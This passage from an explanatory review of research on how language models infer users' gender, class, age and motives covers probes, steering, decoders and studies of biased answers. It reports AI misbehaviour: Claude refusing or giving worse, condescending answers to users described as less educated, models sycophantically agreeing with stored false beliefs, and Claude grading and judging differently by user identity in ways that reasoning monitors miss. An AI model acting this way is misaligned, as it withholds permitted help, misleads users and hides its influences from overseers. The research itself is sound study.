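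The steering results are stronger evidence than the probes' accuracy, but steering towards "wealthy" might work partly by making the model write about expensive things, whoever is asking. Steering also shows that a direction can change the reply, but it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary cue's effect depends on that direction. Researchers could measure this by blocking the direction and checking how much of the cue's effect disappears.

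Chen and colleagues trained the probes only on synthetic conversations, but the probes also predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit users from their comments with 89.5% accuracy, so they had learned more than the style of role-played users. However, Reddit comments can contain obvious cues to gender, and without a comparison to a classifier that uses only the comments' wording, the figure doesn't show what the language model contributed. The researchers originally included a non-binary category but removed it because non-binary identity was conflated with sexual orientation in both the generated data and the probes.

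Single words can also change the inferred traits. The forum post *What gives you away* reports that adding a phrase about price changed the inferred socioeconomic status in 27% of prompt pairs. Luxury terms such as "five-star" changed it in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget terms such as "cheapest" in only 1 of 16. The sample is small, but the difference would make sense if people at all income levels look for bargains.

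### When stereotypes conflict with what users say

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, separated stated traits from stereotypical cues. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them on three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In each conversation, the user introduced themselves and then asked six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some introductions stated the user's age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, and others stated none of these. The questions mentioned either neutral items, such as bread, or items stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup.

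The probes were trained only on the introductions, with an extra category for "no information". A word counter trained on the same introductions would have learned nothing about miso soup. If a probe responds to miso soup, the language model must already represent it in a way that resembles a stated identity.

The models inferred users' identities from stereotypical cues for many groups. When the user asked about stereotypically Asian items without stating a race, the probe for Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the items were neutral. For Llama, the rate rose from 0% to 24.6%. If the user then asked "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. But when the user asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Testing a model only by asking it directly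 what it has inferred would miss these inferences.

The probes also had flaws. In neutral conversations, those for Llama and Gemma increasingly classified users as children. But Neplenbroek and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on probes. They compared the surprisal of each group's name after "I think the race of this user is". Surprisal is lower when the model assigns a word a higher probability. This test also showed clear effects of stereotypes.

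Stating an identity reduced these effects but did not always prevent them. When stereotypes conflicted with the stated identity, Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. Gemma was affected more. For non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probe predicted the stereotyped group 56–74% of the time and the stated one only 24–39%. Gemma also mentioned the stereotyped gender in 8–26% more of its answers to indirect questions, such as requests for advice. A man who says he is a man and then talks about designing clothes could therefore get advice meant for a woman. The other two models' answers showed no consistent increase of this kind, so a change in the activations doesn't always change the answers.

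Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct the errors by steering. Steering towards the user's stated group worked well. At the end of the conversation, that group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of cases, and for many groups in 100% of cases. The models also mentioned the group more often in their answers. If the steering was too strong, however, the answer contained only the group's name.

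Steering towards "no information" mostly failed when the user had stated no identity, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Correcting a wrong guess was therefore easier than removing a guess altogether, which is a problem when the best choice is not to guess, as with the cautious answer C in the earlier example. One possible reason is that the probe learned this category from greetings such as "Hello, I want to ask you some questions", which may not resemble the state of a model that has cues about the user but doesn't use them.

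### Reading beliefs instead of labels

Most probes are trained to predict who the user really is, which is the wrong target for finding out what the language model has inferred, because the model may be mistaken. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, by Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organization Transluce, instead used the model's "revealed belief". The researchers asked the model follow-up questions whose answers depend on the trait, and a second language model judged what each answer assumed. For example, if a model tells a user to renew a driver's licence at an office in Tokyo, it is treating the user as a resident of Japan.

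They used this method to build a dataset covering 80 attributes, from marital status to how often someone exercises. They kept only the examples in which the model's answers matched the trait the prompt suggested, which left about 79,000 for Llama 3.1 8B and 110,000 for Llama 3.1 70B. They then trained a decoder, using the method from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024). The decoder is a copy of the language model that receives the activations from the user's message and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Unlike a linear probe, which needs new training for each trait, a decoder can answer questions about traits that were not in its training data.

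Choi and colleagues tested the decoder for the 8B model on real conversations from the PRISM dataset. It identified the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they asked the language model directly. It matched the model's own inference, as revealed by two follow-up questions, 73% of the time, better than a linear probe trained on the users' actual genders. This supports the view that a model's inferences differ from the truth and need to be measured separately. However, 61% is far below the accuracies on role-played users, and the researchers kept only conversations in which both follow-up questions revealed the same gender.

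The beliefs a model reveals about a user also depend on the follow-up question. When Choi and colleagues asked the 8B model to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Requests for a Wikipedia biography box and an obituary worked better. For other attributes, and for the 70B model, every question they tried was heavily biased. A model may therefore have no single belief about a user's gender that holds across tasks.

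They also used the decoder for steering, adjusting the activations until the decoder's answer changed, for example from "female" to "male". When the decoder was connected to all the layers, this also changed the language model's behaviour. When it took activations from one middle layer, the behaviour did not reliably change. This shows that a method can read a trait accurately without finding what controls the reply.

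Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made the decoder's evidence easier to inspect by compressing each token's activations to 16 active concepts out of 32,768 and requiring the decoder to answer from those alone. In one example, a hidden instruction indicated that the user was male, and the user asked about signs of hormonal imbalance. The relevant concepts included ones for the names "Jeff" and "Luis", although neither name appeared in the conversation. The inference that the user was male seems to have drawn on associations with men's names.

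Circuit tracing looks at still smaller parts of the model, its individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a neuron's contribution to an output by multiplying its activation by how strongly the output responds to it, with that response calculated in a simplified version of the model. The researchers then change the neurons with the largest contributions to check that the output changes as expected. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 257 neurons that were important for naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, including groups for "Texas" and for "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

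Arora and colleagues also applied the method to user modelling. Choi and colleagues tested their decoder independently, using edits derived from circuit tracing. The decoder predicted how the edits would change the model's behaviour, although its training had included no such edits. This agreement matters because one method starts from the model's answers and the other from its neurons.

### How detailed the inferred picture is

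Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to isolate a language model's whole picture of its user in 128 numbers. They first asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation, covering 13 attributes such as gender, income, emotional state and trust in AI. Its answers gave a probability for each option. They then compressed the activations h from the conversation into a short user vector v and added it to the activations of a second copy of the model, which saw the questions but not the conversation:

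v = A × h

h′ = h₂ + B × v

Here h₂ stands for the second copy's own activations. Training adjusted only A and B, to make the second copy give the same probabilities as the first. Information about the user could reach the second copy only through v.

Probes trained on the compressed representation v predicted the model's answers almost as well as probes trained on the full activations, with a difference of at most 4% in all three models tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the user vector changed 78% of the targeted answers, compared with 21% for steering the full activations directly and 13% for adding a random vector of the same size. Steering with the user vector also changed details in free writing, such as the main character of a story.

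Holmov and colleagues cast doubt on probes trained on prompts that state the user's traits. They trained one following Neplenbroek and colleagues' approach, and on Llama it scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on ordinary conversations. A probe trained on ordinary conversations scored about 0.7 on both. Part of the drop may have occurred because the correct answer was the stated trait in the first test but the model's own multiple-choice answer in the second. Still, the drop is a reason to rely more on Neplenbroek and colleagues' evidence from surprisal and written answers than on their exact probe percentages.

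Most of the user vector was the same for everyone. The vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.92 with their overall mean, where 1 means they all point in the same direction. Squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, so only about a fifth of a typical vector's squared length distinguished one user from another. The mean corresponded to a male, European, middle-income, apolitical user with good intentions, though only the inference of good intentions was confident. This default user plays the same role as Grundy's ANY-PERSON. A small difference between vectors can still have a large effect on the reply, so that fraction doesn't measure how much personalization users get.

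The traits were also hard to separate. When Holmov and colleagues changed one attribute in Llama, the answers about the other twelve changed 37% of the time on average. Four differences between users lay almost along a single line: hostile or conversational, adversarial or well-meaning, sceptical or trusting of AI, and intolerant or tolerant of its errors. Moving the inferred user along that line also changed how often the model refused requests. The model could therefore represent someone who merely distrusts AI much like someone who means harm. The traits may be linked because more than half of the training conversations were adversarial prompts, in which hostility and bad intentions tend to occur together.

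The model's picture of a user thus resembles a set of overlapping stereotypes more than a file of separate facts, and it covers more than demographics. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* describes personas in terms of what a user knows, intends, feels and believes, and finds that each persona occupies several dimensions rather than a single direction. In *Verbalizing LLMs’ assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) link sycophancy to assumptions about a user's motives, such as whether they want information or reassurance.

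Researchers don't know how much more detailed a model's picture of a user gets, partly because their methods can find only what they ask about. A multiple-choice question about income with three options can't reveal whether the model has inferred that someone earns well but has large debts. Forcing a choice can also make an inference look more definite than it was. Researchers can ask the decoders open questions, but the decoders' training still rewarded them for naming categories. None of these experiments tested whether a model had inferred what a particular person wanted from a particular conversation, which an assistant would need to know to serve that person rather than someone similar.

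## How inferred group membership changes the answers people get

A model's guess about someone's gender or income affects that person only if it changes the reply. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, studied how cues shape the guess and how the guess shapes the reply. They trained probes for gender, race and social class on four open models: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo 2 1B from the United States. In the training prompts, users stated their own traits beside someone else's, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so a probe had to identify which trait was the user's and could not rely on the word "rich" alone.

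The researchers then used prompts that mentioned only a name, a job or a taste. The gender probe for Magistral would put a typically male and a typically female first name in the right order 98.9% of the time. Across 50 occupations, the gender that the probes read from the three larger models had a rank correlation of 0.79 to 0.87 with the share of women in each job in US labour statistics. Inferred class matched wages less closely, at 0.40 to 0.70.

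They also compared the probes with a survey in which 398 Americans placed 59 items, such as limousines, rap and steak, on scales of gender, race and class. GPT-OSS put 80% of pairs in the same order as the survey for gender and race, and 68% for class (chance would give 50%). For class, it did well on vehicles (89%) but was close to guessing on music and clothes. The associations probably come from training text. The more often women held a job in a sample of OLMo's public training data, the more female OLMo's representation of a user with that job was (correlation 0.80).

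Bouchaud and Ramaciotti gave GPT-5 200 pairs of jobs, each pairing a stereotypically male job with a stereotypically female one, and asked it to choose between them for a user. When the user asked "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the time and asked for more context. When the prompt instead contained a stored memory that the user did a certain sport, GPT-5 answered, and its choices depended on the sport.

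The size of that effect is unclear because the paper is inconsistent about what its two figures count, 82.7% for male-typed sports and 62.5% for female-typed ones. In the main text, both are shares of stereotypically male jobs, which would make the gap about 20 points. In the methods and the chart caption, they are shares of jobs that match the user's inferred gender. GPT-5 would then have chosen the male-typed job for 82.7% of users with male-typed sports and 37.5% of users with female-typed sports, a gap of about 45 points.

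On either reading, an audit using only the explicit question would have missed the effect. But a sport can suggest temperament as well as gender, and the prompt told GPT-5 to reply with one job and nothing else. A second test avoids the confusion with temperament by using only names. GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names as to users with male-sounding names, and it suggested jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often to the male-sounding group.

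### What a name changes in ordinary requests

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured how a user's name affects the replies to requests that people actually send to ChatGPT. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers replayed the first message of real chats under different names, with six models. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would amount to a harmful stereotype.

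Replies vary by chance, so some pairs will look stereotyped even if the name has no influence. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the pairs that went the other way:

net rate = P(pair fits a harmful stereotype) − P(pair reverses it)

Eloundou and colleagues tested a public prompt asking for 5 simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time to a user called Anthony, but about half the time to one called Ashley. A random pair of replies therefore gives Ashley education and Anthony engineering about 47.5% of the time, and the reverse about 2.5% of the time, for a net rate of about 45%. The difference between the two names disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the prompt.

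Such prompts are rare. Across random English prompts, the net rate for gender was below 0.1%, so if none of them went against the stereotype, fewer than one in 450 could be as sensitive to the name as this one. Story writing had the highest rate, above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while every newer model was below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or overall quality between groups. On the tasks compared, models showed roughly 3 to 12 times as much bias before reinforcement learning, so training on feedback seems to have reduced bias in this case.

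These numbers depend on GPT-4o's judgment of which differences are harmful stereotypes. When the researchers told it which reply had gone to which group, it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, even after they swapped the groups. After they hid the groups, its ratings correlated strongly with human ratings for gender (0.86) but weakly for some racial comparisons (0.34 for Hispanic and White names). The low rates for race are therefore less certain. Swapping names also can't detect differences that arise because groups write differently or ask about different things.

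### Users described as less educated

Much larger effects appear when researchers describe the user outright. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography in front of multiple-choice questions and compared the results with those for the question alone. In one part of the study, the biographies differed in education and country while hobbies and other details stayed the same. The models answered this share of 1,000 science questions correctly:

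| User described as | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

In this comparison, only Claude shows the pattern in the paper's title. GPT-4's scores barely changed here, though they fell two or three points with another set of less educated biographies. Llama did worse with all four of these biographies, and worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. But in another part of the study, Llama scored 89–91% for highly educated users and 74–77% for less educated ones. The researchers had adapted the highly educated users' biographies from real students' web pages and generated the others, so differences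 in wording may explain part of that gap.

Claude also declined to choose an answer for 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. It refused to tell a Russian villager called Alexei which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. Without the biography, it answered "nuclear". The researchers read such refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those to less educated users.

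Claude may have confused its role with the user's in some of these cases. It seems to have treated the user's biography as a character to play, explaining in one reply that "my schoolin'" had covered more practical things and describing in another how people in "my village" think about money. That is still a failure, but a different one from judging that the user can't handle the answer. Claude made that judgement elsewhere, when it told a user that a question seemed to lie outside his life experience.

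Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were also caricatures. In one, Jimmy from Texas writes that he "didn't get much schoolin'", and few people introduce themselves to an assistant this way before asking a science question.

### Guessing from a single neutral question

At the other extreme, some questions contain no clue about who wrote them. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 such questions, including how to apply for a business loan and what to know before going on a cruise. It told the models to infer the writer's gender, race, income and education, and whether the writer lived in a city. The right response was to say that the question didn't reveal this. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 nearly always abstained. Larger models did not consistently abstain more often than smaller ones.

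When the models guessed, they usually described a white, urban, educated and well-off man. This is close to the default user that Holmov and colleagues found inside smaller models. Guessing the majority can often be right, but making the same guess for almost everyone doesn't help a system tell people apart, and it is wrong about the same minority each time.

The models were told to guess, so the audit shows what they would assume when asked, but not whether they make these assumptions unprompted. To test this, Panda and colleagues compared each model's ordinary answer with answers written for a man and for a woman. In the three models tested, the ordinary answer was slightly closer to the one for the gender the model had guessed. The average distances were about 0.9 and differed by only 0.01 to 0.03. The topic could also explain both the guess and the closer match, since a question about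 cybersecurity might lead a model to guess "male" and, separately, to write in a style it also uses for men. Telling the models to abstain removed nearly all guesses about gender and race, but many models still guessed that the writer was well educated.

### Who someone is or what they talked about

Real conversations contain more clues about the user than a neutral question does, but fewer than Jimmy's biography. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used about 34,500 conversations from the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, whose participants had reported their age, gender, education and other characteristics. They added questions to the end of each conversation, using 50 questions each on salary, government benefits, medicine, law and politics, and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B on them.

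Many differences between groups were statistically significant, but they were small. Where salary advice differed significantly, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other four areas, at most two of the 50 answers changed. Recommended salaries differed far more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000. Education and English proficiency, which had the largest effects in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, were among the traits that mattered least. The newer study measured advice rather than factual accuracy and used other models, so it is not a replication, but it suggests that the caricatures contributed to the earlier result.

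The models could rarely identify a user's group, which would have made it hard for them to discriminate by group. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to infer seven traits from each PRISM conversation. It outperformed always guessing the largest group on only two traits, gender and English proficiency. For education it scored 33%, while always guessing the largest group would have scored 60%. Probes on the two smaller models also performed poorly. Earlier studies reported near-perfect accuracy with role-played users, but those results do not carry over to ordinary chats.

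What people had talked about predicted the advice much better. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared pairs of users by whether they shared a group and a topic. The table gives the average difference in the salary that Gemma recommended to the two users:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds $173 to $194, and changing the group adds $4 to $25. Most of the variation remains even when the topic and group are the same, partly because PRISM's 22 topics are broad.

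Llama recommended a higher salary after a conversation about luxury travel and a lower one after a conversation about budget travel or job hunting. The salary questions already stated the job, the city and the applicant's qualifications, so an earlier chat about cheap hotels should have made no difference. Llama was in effect using a coarse user model built from one conversation, without needing to infer anyone's class.

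Groups can still get different answers because they discuss different topics. Younger people talk more about looking for work, so on average they get slightly lower salary recommendations. But when the researchers added topics to their statistical model, the influence of demographic traits fell by only about 15%. Telling the AI models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with political questions.

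The three models above are fairly small. In August 2026, informal tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 separately examined what the models inferred about users and how they used those inferences. One simulated user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment, and both then asked the same salary question. Gemini later estimated the first user's income at $800,000 or more and the second's at around $85,000, yet its salary recommendations differed by only about 2%. Claude behaved similarly. In contrast, book requests with an emoji got more romance novels, and blunt requests got more science fiction and thrillers.

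The tests were small, and an emoji may signal a mood as much as a gender. Still, the results suggest that newer models use what they infer about a user when doing so would look like a matter of personal taste, but not when it would look like discrimination. GPT-5's choices between two jobs don't fit this pattern, perhaps because the prompt allowed only a one-word answer.

### When the model knows exactly who is asking

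If coarseness were the only problem with these guesses, a model that recognized the individual should do better. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested something close to this in a study that the research organization Transluce published in August 2026. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code puts a logged-in user's email address into the model's context. The researchers used this and a short memory file to present Claude with 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans.

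The tasks were unrelated to the user. Claude predicted how it would act in an ethical dilemma, estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, graded another answer, or handled a request that might be harmful. It was less confident with well-known AI figures than with ordinary people, by 1.4 percentage points about its own conduct and 1.5 points about solving the problem. It also graded 0.11 points lower with them on a ten-point scale. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

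Effects for individual people were larger. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence about its own conduct fell by 5 points, almost eight standard deviations from what ordinary identities produced. Claude was also 7 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion. It was 14 points more likely to treat the linguist Emily Bender's borderline requests with suspicion, and it gave her substantive help 13 points less often.

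Some of the 280 identities will stand out by chance, but the researchers repeated the comparison for Askell on 24 models from six families. Reported confidence was lower for Askell than for ordinary users in 22 of them, and the difference was significant in 16. But in a full run on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, Askell ranked 45th, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest shifts. The newest GPT and Claude models hardly ever mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss the effect.

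An answer that deserves a 6 should get a 6 no matter who asks, so a precise user model distorted these grades just as a coarse one might have. It is right to use a trait only when the trait bears on the task, however detailed the user model is.

### When a guess about the group is good enough

For some requests the best answer does depend on the person. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, acting on a guess about the user's type beat the safe answer C only if the guess was right more than 60% of the time. A guess based on group membership can fail in two places. The system may put the person in the wrong group, or the person may not want what most of the group wants. If a is the accuracy of the group label and s is the share of each of two groups that wants the stereotyped answer, then

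chance of giving the right answer = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

The second term counts lucky mistakes, in which the system misclassifies someone who also differs from their own group.

| Accuracy of the group label | Share wanting the stereotyped answer | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 60% | 58% |
| 70% | 80% | 62% |
| 90% | 80% | 74% |

With a 60% share, acting on someone's gender has no net benefit even when the gender is known perfectly, and acting on a label that is 90% accurate does harm. A probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a system should act on its output.

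The formula assumes that people whom the system misclassifies want the same things as the rest of their actual group, but often they don't. A man whom a model classifies as a woman because he dances is more likely than other men to want a dance class. The useful information is that he dances, so the system would do better to use that directly than to infer his gender from it.

An assistant needs stronger grounds for acting on a guess about a user's group when it can give a good answer without guessing. For "ece", it can easily list projects for both meanings, so relying on Ashley's name is hard to justify. For a choice of career, it can ask what the person enjoys, as GPT-5 did when users stated their gender. If it gives a story a heroine because it assumes the user is a woman, a wrong guess does little harm and the user can correct it in a sentence. Eloundou and colleagues note that names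 don't reliably reveal a person's traits, but that some personalization might still raise the expected benefit to users.

The correct option on a science question is the same for everyone, so even a perfectly accurate inference about a user's group would not justify how the science questions were handled. A model could reasonably explain ovulation in plainer words to someone who left school early, but Claude declined to say when it occurs.

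### Age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's age prediction is a coarse classifier in everyday use. Group membership itself matters here because OpenAI wants to treat minors differently whatever they individually prefer. Besides the signals described earlier, the system may use the general topics someone discusses. It can override the date of birth a user gave when signing up.

An account that the system places in the teenage version shows less graphic violence, fewer risky viral challenges, and less content promoting extreme dieting or beauty standards. It also restricts sexual, romantic or violent roleplay and carries no advertising. A linked parent may be able to manage some settings, but not read the conversations. Persona, the company that verifies adults' ages, may ask for a selfie, a government identity document, or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the selfie and document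 within seven days, and OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age.

OpenAI says only that its age prediction is "not perfect". According to The Decoder, drawing on *Wall Street Journal* reporting from early 2026, the system classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate would affect around 12 million of them. The system is supposed to default to the teenage version when it is unsure and, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, when it lacks information. Either the classifier misclassified these teenagers with high confidence, or the 12% describes its raw guesses before that rule applies.

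TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, in which adults are given the teenage version. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how common this is, but even a low error rate would affect many people because most users are adults. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system catches 88 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the 900 adults, the teenage version would have 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of its users would be adults.

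That might still be the right policy. If c is the cost of restricting an adult and h is the harm of treating a minor as an adult, restricting an account is worthwhile when

P(user is a minor) > c / (c + h)

If treating a minor as an adult does nine times as much harm as treating an adult as a minor, the threshold is 10%, far below the 60% in the example with A, B and C. A system with a threshold that low will flag many adults, and the harm to each of them depends on how easily they can correct the mistake. That may be harder than OpenAI's instructions suggest for someone who has no identity documents or is unwilling to send a photograph of their face to a company they don't know.

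## How assumed motives and stored profiles increase agreement

Someone who asks an assistant "Was I wrong?" may want a verdict or comfort, and knowing their age or income would not settle which. The assistant has to assume a motive. It may also have a stored profile of the person's beliefs and self-image. Either the assumption or the profile can make the assistant agree more in a particular conversation, on top of whatever tendency to agree it acquired in training.

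### Assuming that people want reassurance

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions*, Cheng and colleagues asked language models to state their assumptions about users. For each message, a model listed the three it rated most likely and gave each a probability. In one post, a user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved-parking signs at supermarkets. GPT-4o assigned a 50% probability to the user being annoyed by excessive restrictions, 30% to the user suspecting they were in the wrong and wanting reassurance, and 20% to the user resenting social rules.

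The researchers repeated this with 500 messages from each of six datasets. In the three datasets about personal problems, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12–16% of responses on average. For posts from r/AmITheAsshole, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in more than a quarter of responses. For ordinary chats, the most common phrases were about creative writing.

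Some of these users probably did want validation, so the phrase alone doesn't show a mistake. Human annotators compared a model's first, fifth and tenth guesses about a user. They preferred the first guess a little over 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the difference was significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. The test was hard because all three guesses were plausible, but the result suggests that a short message often isn't enough to determine the user's motive.

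Cheng and colleagues also had the models score nine assumptions from 0 to 1, including that the user wanted emotional support, wanted information, or was right. In the replies that followed, models tended to offer more validation when they had given a higher score to emotional support (correlation 0.62), and to accept the user's framing more when they had given a higher score to the user being right (0.47). Asking for the scores could itself make the next reply more sycophantic.

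The researchers then trained probes on two Llama models to predict the scores from the activations, and used the probes to steer the models. Strengthening assumptions such as that the user wanted emotional support made replies more validating and more hedged. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made replies less validating and slightly less likely to accept a doubtful framing. Steering directly against sycophancy worked about as well, but it lowered the replies' quality, as scored by a reward model, sometimes by half or more. Steering the assumptions lowered quality by about 10% at most.

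Steering the model towards the assumption that "the user wants objectivity" made its replies more indirect, with more hedging and vaguer suggestions, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and therefore more direct. A developer who turned up "objectivity" to get franker advice could get vaguer advice instead.

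Steering had only weak and inconsistent effects on factual errors, such as agreeing with a wrong trivia answer or accepting a false belief about cancer treatment. Cheng and colleagues point out that changing a model's assumptions about the user can't give it knowledge it lacks. Assumed motives therefore explain soothing replies to "Was I wrong?" better than they explain factual errors.

The steering results also don't prove that the model contains a distinct assumption about motives. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have learned wording that tends to accompany an assumption, or that some unknown factor may drive both the assumption and the reply. Many of the probes used Llama's activations to predict another model's scores, such as GPT-4o's, and emotional wording alone might be enough for that. To check this, the researchers added sentences such as "Assume the user is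 seeking emotional support" or its negation. All but two of the 63 probes responded in the right direction, which is hard to explain by emotional wording alone.

### What people expect from a machine

Cheng and colleagues argue that models assume users want reassurance because they learned from conversations between people, and people want different things from each other than from a machine. To test this, they showed the same questions to two groups of crowdworkers. One group said what kind of support the asker was seeking, while the other imagined putting the question to an AI and said what kind they would expect. The options were information, esteem support (such as validation or encouragement) and emotional support (such as empathy).

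For questions written to seek validation implicitly, 94% of answers in the first group named esteem or emotional support, compared with 58% in the AI group. For posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the figures were 68% and 54%. The models' validation-seeking scores averaged above 0.72, close to the human pattern.

However, the two groups answered slightly different questions, and someone can want comfort while still expecting a machine to offer facts. A second task used more closely matched wording, asking annotators to infer the writer's intent from text labelled either as a message or as a message to an AI. They again chose information and practical help more often when the label mentioned an AI, so the gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The study didn't test whether training on human conversation causes the models' assumptions.

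Even in the AI group, more than half of the answers named esteem or emotional support. An assistant that always assumed people wanted such support would be right 54–58% of the time on these questions, just short of the 60% a guess needed to beat the safe answer C in the earlier example. An assistant can often avoid guessing by acknowledging that a quarrel was painful and also saying that the user should apologize. Even someone who wants reassurance may not benefit from it.

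### How a stored profile reaches the model

An assumption about motive can change from one message to the next, but a stored profile carries over into later conversations. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. A memory system extracts statements from past conversations and stores them. When the user makes a new request, the system retrieves statements that seem related and inserts them into the text the model reads before answering.

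*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts users have extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest these assistants usually add a fixed set of memories to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, instead of retrieving relevant ones. A model might then read that the user is vegetarian and, on the next line, that the user thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from space. It should adapt a recipe to the user's diet, but it should not change an answer about the Great Wall to match the user's belief.

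Xiang and colleagues tested this kind of mistake by placing a user's false belief before a neutral factual question. All three models became less accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was affected most. Its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that followed the false belief rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

PersistBench tests whether a stored belief or trait biases an answer that should be objective. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any one of three answers was biased. The median failure rate across 18 models was about 97%, but because of this method, the figure is weak evidence about everyday use. The differences between models are more informative, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate at 59%.

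Filtering out irrelevant memories did not solve the problem. When Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only memories whose wording met a strict threshold of similarity to the question, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but the rate at which models failed to make full use of helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Using a language model as the filter left sycophancy almost unchanged. One likely reason is that a misleading belief is often about the same topic as the question, so a relevance filter lets it through.

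### When an accurate profile increases agreement

In the third part of their study at Meta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an accurate profile of the user increased sycophancy, which suggests that knowing too little about the user is not its only cause. They wrote 3,298 messages, each tailored to a particular invented user and designed to draw agreement from the model, and gave them to 14 models with different material placed before the message. Their grader, described earlier, counted only agreement with claims that the model should have challenged.

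| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching profile, one paragraph long | +6.97 |
| Profile of a different person | Close to 0 |
| Unrelated maths, science and coding text | −1.45 |
| Matching profile, then the unrelated text | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then a conversation with the same person | +3.53 |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |

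The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect weakened when 32,000 tokens of other text separated the profile from the message. Personal conversation raised agreement even when it came from a different person, so part of the effect may come from the social tone rather than knowledge of the user.

An accurate profile can have this effect when a system gains from agreement as well as from being right. Suppose that an answer earns 1 point for being correct and 2 for agreeing with the user, and that 30% of users hold a certain false belief while the rest hold the true one. A system that knows nothing about the individual expects 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4 points from the correct answer and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 from the false one, so it tells everyone the truth. If a profile shows that a particular user holds the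 false belief, the correct answer earns 1 point and the false one earns 2. More generally, if p is the probability that the user holds the false belief, the false answer wins when

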